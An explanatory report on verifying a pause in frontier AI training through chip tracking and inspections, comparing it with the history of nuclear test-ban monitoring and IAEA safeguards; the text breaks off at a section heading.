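# Using automated monitoring to enforce a pause on frontier AI development

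## What a pause would require monitoring to show

A pause on frontier AI development is an agreed halt to the training or research that would advance the most capable AI systems, while people keep using the systems that already exist. "Frontier" means at or near the best performance of any existing model, and most work at that level happens in the United States and China. Researchers have drafted several plans for a pause, and all of them have to address the risk that a party that stops while its rival secretly continues may end up worse off than if neither had stopped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, points out that states may refuse to limit their own AI for this reason. Automated monitoring is the proposed remedy. It would combine chip registers, sensors inside data centers, satellites,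 and AI systems that read through the records, so that each side could tell whether the other had stopped.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

A language model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. The weights determine what the model does, and software sets them automatically during training. The software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this first stage pretraining. They then train the model further, on selected examples and by rewarding answers that pass some test,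 until it follows instructions or writes working code.

Inference is the use of a trained model. When a user types a question, the chips compute an answer without changing the model's weights. Training and inference can run on the same chips, so a data center drawing full power might be serving customers or training the next model, and the two look the same from outside the building.

Engineers measure a training run by its total of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb, for a model that uses all its weights on every token, is

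FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of account, manages very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so 2,000 of them would finish that run in about five weeks.

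Monitoring usually focuses on compute because outsiders can count chips. Better algorithms and better data also make models more capable, but they leave little for an inspector to find, since an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Chips are expensive and specialized, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues give these as the reasons a limit on AI training is practical to verify at all.

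Training compute remains a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. Baker and colleagues note that even solid proof that a run stayed below a certain number of operations does not establish that the limit was the right one. Algorithmic progress adds to the problem, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

### Verification and enforcement

A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The things it lists to attest to go well beyond the size of a training run and include safety tests, evaluation results and the uses of a model after release. Enforcement prevents, stops or penalizes a breach, and can exist with or without verification, just as verification can exist without enforcement.

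Some proposed devices would both monitor compliance and enforce it. A security feature inside a chip could log the chip's work as evidence, and a slightly different version could block unlicensed work. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such dual-purpose mechanisms and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, because anyone who controlled enforcement alone would have power over everyone's computers.

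When a state turns inspectors away, they cannot see whether a forbidden training run is taking place. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can still presume a violation from the refusal, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or define the refusal itself as a breach. Monitoring can therefore work without observing a forbidden run, provided that the parties have agreed beforehand how to treat a refusal.

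### Two proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would plausibly lead to human extinction if anyone built it soon. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

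That ceiling is low. By the estimates the drafters cite, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid training either model again. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. The parties could change the limits later.

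The treaty would also prohibit keeping a concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval. An owner who stayed under the hardware limit could therefore evade the approval requirement fairly easily, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban.

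To apply these rules, member states would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to monitored sites. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, and each would keep its own means of checking the other. Other clauses restrict research that could make the compute limits ineffective. Penalties range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a superintelligence project.

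All this monitoring would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up, likely within a couple of years. They believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will for it does not exist.

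The other proposal, *AI 2040*, is a year-by-year story of how a policy package called "Plan A" might play out. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 and calls it primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, and superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted decisively.

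Plan A aims mainly to reduce secrecy. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the powers deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the plan's text, describes how the parties would move their chips to licensed "whitesites" open to foreign auditors, with at least 98.5 percent of all chips covered.

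The AI Futures Project has a separate name, Plan S, for a halt that comes first and stays in place. Its researcher Eli Lifland gives the Scher treaty as an example. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* raises two objections to a complete and permanent halt. The first is that it would probably collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in a worse political climate. The second is that it could not stop every covert project, so the danger from some secret developer would grow the longer the halt lasted. The Scher treaty is meant to end once superintelligence can be built safely, but its drafters allow that this may take decades, so both objections apply to it.

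In both proposals most chips keep running, because the world goes on using the AI it has. This is much of what makes the monitoring hard. It is fairly easy to check that a data center has shut down, but if it may run a chatbot and may not train the chatbot's successor, somebody has to find out what the chips are computing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says the tools for this are not ready. If that is right, a treaty signed now to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to switch back on.

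### Four checks

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Two involve checking the uses of compute that an operator has reported, preferably with technology that keeps models and data confidential, and the other two concern unreported uses. The tasks apply to a pause as follows.

| Task | What inspectors ask | A breach it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reports | Did the reported job really produce these models and outputs? | An operator reports inference and trains instead |
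| Compliance of reported work | Do the reported models, data and code obey the rule? | An openly reported run exceeds the FLOP limit |
| Full accounting at known sites | Do the reported jobs add up to everything the chips did? | An operator reports the work of most chips and trains on the rest |
| Absence of hidden sites | Does anyone hold a secret data center, or many scattered chips working together? | A state trains in a bunker |

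Success at one task does not make up for failure at another. Suppose a known site holds 10,000 H100s, and its operator truthfully reports that 9,000 of them are serving customers. Every report would pass every test, yet the other 1,000 chips, supposedly idle, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. To catch that, monitors would have to account for the site's computing capacity with an error of less than a tenth, and do so more often than every twelve days.

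The RAND framework does not cover everything the Scher treaty would ban. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months, but using a thousand chips for twelve days would be enough to break the treaty. Methods that satisfied the RAND criteria might therefore miss violations of the treaty. The framework is also an analysis based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It describes six largely independent layers of verification that states could eventually combine, but Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

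### How good the monitoring has to be

Four quantities describe any alarm system, including a smoke alarm. The detection threshold is the lowest concentration of smoke that the alarm reliably detects. The detection probability is the chance that it sounds for a fire of a given size. The false-alarm rate is how often it sounds when there is no fire, such as when someone burns toast. Timeliness is whether it sounds early enough for people to escape. Making the alarm more sensitive lets it detect smaller fires but also causes more false alarms.

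For a pause, the threshold is an amount of hidden computing. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes Plan A's estimate that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Even a small share of world compute can be large relative to a training limit, since 1.5 million H100s could in theory do 10^24 operations in about eleven minutes.

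False alarms matter because violations should be rare. Suppose inspectors carry out 1,000 inspections a year, and at one of the sites the operator is violating the pause. If inspections detect 90 percent of violations and have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the inspectors can expect about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. A government that treated every alarm as proof would nearly always be accusing an innocent operator, but one that got used to dismissing alarms might dismiss a real one.

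Repeated checks are more likely to catch a violation than a single check. If each check independently has probability p of catching it, n checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Three monthly inspections, each with a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, have a combined chance of 87.5 percent. Monthly inspections are of little use against a training run that takes twelve days, because the run is over by the second visit and the trained model is a file that someone can copy and take away.

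This arithmetic also applies to the worry that covert projects grow more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. A thousand hidden chips running for ten years would do about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly three hundred times the Scher treaty's limit. The monitors would also have ten years to find them, but a longer pause favors the monitors only if each check has some real chance, p, of detecting the hidden site.

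### Where politics stood in December 2026

The most prominent call for monitoring tools in 2026 came from employees of frontier AI companies, who published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28. More than 1,200 of them had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The statement says the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately pace automated AI development, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. It does not ask for a pause. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his researchers had helped shape the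 letter, and he had talked with the White House about building such tools.

Pacing is a looser idea than pausing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) explicitly says that pacing does not mean halting training. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on limits, and governments would seek an understanding with China while taking the challenges of verifying compliance seriously. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting such evaluators.

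Governments have not gone as far. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that on September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

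Fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House then took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But a hotline would carry only what each side chose to report, so neither side could use it to check on the other.

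At the start of December 2026, no pause was in force. In that second essay, published on November 30, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for a slowdown. He announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed the next day and urged a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

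## How nuclear test bans were monitored

For nearly seventy years, governments have tried to detect their rivals' nuclear tests from a distance. Their instruments have improved greatly, but the arguments about whether the instruments were good enough did not change in step with those improvements.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismometers can record the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometers away. P-waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, arrive first. S-waves, which shear the rock sideways, travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P-waves. Surface waves spread along the top of the crust. Analysts compare arrival times at several stations to work out the event's time, location and depth.

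After detecting an event, seismologists have to decide whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong P-waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, produces stronger S-waves and surface waves. Seismologists therefore give each event two magnitudes, one from the waves that pass through the Earth's interior and one from surface waves. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reproduces Nevada data in which earthquakes made surface waves more than six times larger, on average, than explosions with the same interior-wave magnitude. Seismologists also use depth, since an event more than ten kilometers down is unlikely to be a bomb.

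Small events are harder to classify because their surface waves disappear into the background noise. Often only nearby stations record them clearly, and the waves reach those stations through the crust and upper mantle, where varied rock distorts them. Small events are also far more common. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4 and about 210 exceed magnitude 3, according to the US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Seismologists have learned to compare high-frequency P- and S-waves at stations within about 1,600 kilometers, which in some regions has let them identify explosions of only a few tons.

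A large chemical explosion can resemble a small nuclear one, so proving that a small blast was nuclear would probably require radioactive debris, such as xenon gas seeping out of the ground, or inspectors at the site.

### The 1958 experts and their control posts

Eastern and Western scientists met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a test ban. They had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). The only method they accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes was to check whether the ground first moved upward at every seismic station, as it should after an explosion. This method later proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the first movement.

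The size of the network depended on the smallest test it had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan.

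Richards and Zavales report that the Soviets estimated the other 10 percent at 20 unidentified events a year, and the Americans at 100. The Western scientists wanted every suspicious event inspected. The Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

The technical agreement did not last. In January 1959 the American negotiators announced that new tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected, so the Geneva network's threshold would be nearer 20 kilotons than five. Only two of the eight underground explosions in the new series had given data good enough to assess the system. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the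 number of earthquakes, underestimated what the network could detect, and applied a relation between magnitude and yield that did not fit Soviet rock.

Other surprises made the monitoring look worse. When the United States set off a three-kiloton device in New Mexico in December 1961, the standard analysis placed it about 130 kilometers underground, though its true depth was 350 meters. Inspection rules that the Soviet Union had proposed would have counted the event as an earthquake. Seismologists could correct such errors once they knew how fast waves traveled through the local rock, but to measure that speed in a new region they needed events whose true positions they already knew.

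Both sides had stopped testing during these talks. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in 1961 with its largest test series yet. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research for these tests during the three-year halt. Seismometers could not have detected that work. American weapons laboratories were not even allowed to buy cable during the halt, because the purchase might have looked like preparation for testing.

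### Three inspections or seven

In 1960 the United States proposed about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union later offered three. Both governments said they wanted a treaty, and they haggled over the number for the next three years.

A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. In December 1962, Kennedy wrote that Khrushchev seemed to think an American envoy had offered to accept two to four inspections (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). The envoy said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev replied in January that he considered inspection generally unnecessary and would allow two or three a year solely to get an agreement. He also worried that inspectors would spy on the way to a site, and Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against it.

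By April the gap had narrowed to three inspections against seven. The joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), shows that the two sides had also not settled how inspectors would work. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first, while the Western leaders wanted to settle most of the details before agreeing to a number.

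*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the proposed quotas of seven and three inspections a year were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from seismology. In 1962, American research suggested that 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more would occur in the Soviet Union each year. By a rough calculation, if inspectors chose among these events at random, seven inspections would have a 47 to 70 percent chance of reaching a given event, and three would have a 20 to 30 percent chance. Seven would therefore have been a much stronger deterrent to a single test, but a government planning a series of tests would have run a serious risk even with three.

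The parties eventually gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty they signed in August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It included no inspections or control system because each side assumed that its own intelligence tools would be enough. Testing moved underground, where the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did little to slow weapons development.

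They also find that by the late 1960s seismology could meet the requirements the United States had set in 1963, although nobody ever built the Geneva network. Better science in 1963 might still not have produced a complete ban, because opposition in Congress was strong enough that the treaty might have failed in the Senate even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections.

### The 150-kiloton limit

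In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored any of these limits.

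Under this treaty the monitors had to measure explosions that everyone could detect. Seismologists estimate the yield Y, in kilotons, from the interior-wave magnitude m, with formulas that they fit to past tests. The National Research Council gives these two:

Nevada: m = 4.05 + 0.75 log Y

Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The constants in the formula for estimating yield from magnitude differ between test sites because hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves. A 150-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put 6.1 into the Nevada formula would get more than 500 kilotons and wrongly report a gross violation. American scientists had known of the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

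The US government nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine, who opposed the government's position, say that a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit after the best available correction, but by no more than the expected random scatter. All the results were consistent, at the 90 percent confidence level, with yields of 150 kilotons or less. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, presented the opposing view that remote seismic methods were too inaccurate to verify the limit effectively.

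To address this difficulty, the treaty required the two governments to exchange yields and other data from past tests once they ratified it, so that each could calibrate its formulas for the other's test sites. But the United States did not ratify it, partly because senators doubted the measurements, so the data that would have improved the measurements did not arrive until June 1988.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushes it. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster. This is more direct than measuring waves that have traveled through a thousand kilometers of rock whose properties are uncertain.

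Seismologists could then test their methods on a Soviet explosion that both governments had observed at close range. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated its yield at 118 kilotons from four stations within 750 kilometers, using a wave that travels through the crust and so largely avoids the hot rock deeper under Nevada. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined two other seismic measurements and obtained 113 kilotons. The estimates agreed to within 5 percent, after years of dispute about errors several times that size, although one explosion cannot validate a formula for every site.

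In September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with long new verification protocols attached. Van der Vink and Paine think the measurement problem had been mainly a reason for delay, and that the real obstacle to tighter limits was several US administrations' wish to keep testing. This is an advocate's reading, but the choice of a 150-kiloton limit supports it, since the two lower figures considered were equally easy to monitor.

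### The network today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. By February 2026, 178 countries had ratified it, but it had not entered into force because nine countries whose ratification it requires had not done so (CTBTO, 2026). The CTBTO, an organization in Vienna, runs the treaty's monitoring.

The monitoring works anyway. The CTBTO reports that 307 of the 337 facilities planned for its International Monitoring System have been certified. The design includes 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of them also measure xenon. Eleven stations detect sound in the oceans, and 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere.

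The National Research Council estimated what the primary seismic stations could detect in 2007, when 38 of them were sending data. Its estimates assume that nobody tries to muffle the explosion. The smallest detectable yield is lower where the local rock carries seismic waves well, as in much of Russia and China, than where it carries them poorly, as in Iran.

| Region | Chance of detection | Magnitude | Yield where rock carries waves well | Yield where it carries them poorly |
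|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 90% | 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 90% | 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 10% | 3.0 | 35 tons | 90 tons |

The CTBTO quotes a higher threshold, about 500 tons, for recognizing an event as consistent with a nuclear test. The Council's figure is for detecting an event at enough stations to locate it.

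A government that wants a 90 percent chance of escaping detection has to limit its test to the yield in the last row of the table, which the network would detect only one time in ten. That yield is about a third of the usual threshold. Each additional test lowers the chance of escaping detection every time. The National Research Council calculates that a 90 percent chance for one test falls to 73 percent over three.

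The CTBTO detects and locates events and sends the data to every member state, but the treaty leaves it to the states to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The United States has better sensors of its own, but it cannot always release their data because much of that system is secret. The shared CTBTO data gives it evidence it can use in public.

### Hiding a blast in a cavity

In early 1959 the physicist Albert Latter proposed a way to defeat seismic monitoring. If a country set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would flex without cracking or melting. Most of the energy would raise the gas pressure in the cavity, and distant stations would record a much smaller explosion. Latter calculated that the signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300. When Bethe and Latter presented the idea in Geneva, the Soviet delegates asked why a country that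 wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it.

The first experiments used chemical explosives in a salt mine. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960) concluded from them that the principle was correct and that a factor of 300 was still the best estimate. It also suggested that a country could hide a 20-kiloton explosion from the Geneva network in a cavity no bigger than some existing ones. Richards and Zavales, looking back, say the experiments supported the principle but pointed to a factor below 300.

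The idea has rarely been tested with nuclear explosions. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton device, Sterling, in a salt cavity that a larger explosion had created in Mississippi. Computer models had predicted that the cavity would reduce the signal by a factor of about 125, but the measured factor was 72. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 meters across at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. Later models adjusted to fit Sterling gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, but distant stations measured only 12 to 15 because the cavity was too small for so large a bomb. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion, and news reports at the time said that analysts had promptly identified it as a muffled nuclear test.

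A violator would also have to build the cavity. Fully muffling a five-kiloton explosion in salt takes a sphere about 73 meters across at a depth of some 900 meters, according to the National Research Council. The cheapest method is to dissolve the salt, which takes roughly seven cubic meters of fresh water per cubic meter of salt. A sphere that size would require about 1.4 million cubic meters of water and a way to dispose of the brine unnoticed. The cavity must then stay open while filled with air, and large salt cavities at about that depth have collapsed. Blasting out a cavity is no easier to hide, because it takes an explosion 14 to 20 times larger than the test it would later conceal.

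Hard rock is more common than salt, but nobody is known to have tried a muffled nuclear test in it. Chemical explosions in hard rock suggest that muffling would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40. The rock usually contains cracks through which xenon could escape, and a muffled explosion does not melt the rock, which would seal them. The tester would have to solve all these problems without trial explosions to check the solutions, and would have to keep everyone involved quiet.

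The Council judged that a tester could plausibly hide an explosion of no more than a few kilotons in most of the world, and no more than a few hundred tons at a closely monitored site. No known remote method can detect an experiment inside a steel vessel if it releases less nuclear energy than a ton of TNT. The Council accepted this gap because it found no significant advantage that a country would gain from such tests.

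### Three disputed events

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A White House panel led by the engineer Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite. Some US intelligence analysts thought it was a nuclear test, and the dispute has never been fully settled.

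On August 16, 1997, seismologists detected a small event near Russia's Arctic test site, and some US officials at first suspected a nuclear test. More careful analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers from the site, and a smaller tremor followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. Experts advising the CIA concluded that autumn that the event had not been nuclear. Seismologists could resolve this case because they had more stations and a more accurate location for the event, whereas in the Vela case there was no second clear signal to compare with the first.

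The most recent dispute began in February 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test on June 22, 2020. A senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, said China had muffled the explosion to hide it, according to NDTV's *How A 2020 Tremor Through Central Asia Unmasked China's Nuclear Secrets*. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at the Lop Nur test site. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion."

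China denied the charge and called it a pretext for resuming American tests. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, first said on February 6 that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day in question (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). On February 17 he added that it had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds and about 60 kilometers apart. Both were far below the 500-ton threshold, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. Ben Dando, an outside expert, told NPR (2026) that the event might have been natural, and pointed out that the signal was weak and came from a single station.

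In the National Research Council's formula for small explosions, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons without muffling, if Yeaw's magnitude is comparable to the one the formula uses. Lop Nur has no thick salt, so a tester there would have to muffle the explosion in hard rock, and a muffling factor of 20 to 40 would put the true yield at 400 to 800 tons. The Council described China's test site as well monitored and thought a tester could hide a few hundred tons there, so a muffled test of that size would have been at or beyond that limit. The calculation also assumes that the event was an explosion.

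Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a member could request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, and inspectors could look for radioactive gas and other traces. Floyd noted that no such inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force. The United States and China are among the countries that have not ratified it. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the US government complained in a 2020 report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

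### Lessons for AI

The physics that makes nuclear tests detectable does not apply to AI training. An explosion unavoidably sends waves through the Earth, and even setting it off in a very good cavity only makes them smaller. A training run emits almost nothing that a distant station could detect. A data center's heat and power use may reveal the building, but ordinary inference also uses power and produces heat. Test-ban monitors had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, which occur independently of any weapons program, whereas a data center's operator controls both the forbidden work and the permitted work around it and can try to make one resemble the other.

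A given seismic magnitude from a given kind of rock also indicates the same yield today as it did in 1996, whereas a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. The Council could accept that tests below one ton might go undetected because it had decades of weapons experience to judge that they mattered little. There is no comparable experience with AI to show that a small hidden training run is harmless, which is why the Scher treaty's ceiling is so low.

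The political experience of test bans is more useful. Governments argued for years over formulas that a data exchange and one joint experiment could have improved much earlier. The AI equivalent would be for each country to carry out a known training run at its own data center while the other measured it with its own instruments, before either had made any accusations. The 1963 quota and the 2020 allegation suggest that countries should agree on inspection terms in advance, because remote sensors will sometimes raise alarms that their data cannot explain. Daley thinks the comparison helps mainly with such questions of method. Agreements between nuclear powers often depended on each side accepting that it would remain vulnerable to the other's weapons, and a country that expected a lasting lead in AI would have less reason to accept limits.

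The partial test ban of 1963 prohibited only the tests that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, and the weapons laboratories continued testing underground. A pause that covered only large, visible data centers could similarly push AI development into smaller or hidden ones. Researchers could also use a pause to prepare for later work without violating it, as weapons researchers did during the 1958–61 testing moratorium. Seismology offers little help with either problem. Counting chips, as nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium, is closer to what monitors would need.

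## How nuclear safeguards detect diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that governments are not taking uranium or plutonium from them to make weapons. It calls this work safeguards, and calls the removal of material for weapons or for unknown purposes diversion. It made its first field inspection in 1962. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, every member except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities.

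The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists three things inspectors try to detect in those countries: diversion from declared sites, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else. Accounting is best at detecting the removal of material that a government has declared. Inspectors checking an AI pause would face similar problems, because owners might move chips, misuse them in place, or never report them.

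### Balancing the books

A government first declares its nuclear sites, their designs and the material in them. Each site has one or more accounting zones. The operator measures and records whatever enters or leaves a zone, and from time to time measures everything inside it. Inspectors compare these records with the government's reports, then make their own checks by counting, weighing and sampling containers.

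Inspectors call any shortfall at the end of the period "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (B + X − Y) − E

B is the measured stock at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and E is the measured stock at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 200 kg, it should hold 600 kg. If the operator measures 597 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

Whether 3 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) is alarming depends on the form of the material. Many reactors use fuel in solid assemblies that inspectors can count one by one, so the MUF should be exactly zero, and any other result means something is wrong. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel and extracts the plutonium. It handles liquids and powders, and every measurement of them has some error, so a nonzero MUF is normal there. The IAEA expects an error (one standard deviation) of 0.2 percent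 at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25 percent at a waste store. These values are based on operating experience up to the 1970s.

Some of the error is random and shrinks when technicians average repeated measurements. Repetition does not reduce the error from a badly calibrated scale, which is off by the same amount each time.

Inspectors test whether the material unaccounted for (MUF) is larger than measurement error can explain. They generally set the test so that a plant with no diversion fails it about 1 percent of the time. A diverter can try to take so little material that the shortfall, recorded honestly, could pass for measurement error. Or the diverter can falsify the records so that the books balance, and hope that inspectors do not check the containers with missing material.

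To catch falsified records, inspectors measure a random sample of containers. The IAEA's formula for the size of the sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers that a diverter would have to empty. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg, or four cans. They need to measure 88 cans for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty can, and 32 cans for a 50 percent chance. A diverter could instead take 40 grams from every can. Every can in the sample would then be short, but only by 2 percent, which a quick radiation check might not reveal. Inspectors therefore combine many quick checks with a few precise laboratory measurements.

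### How much material, and how soon

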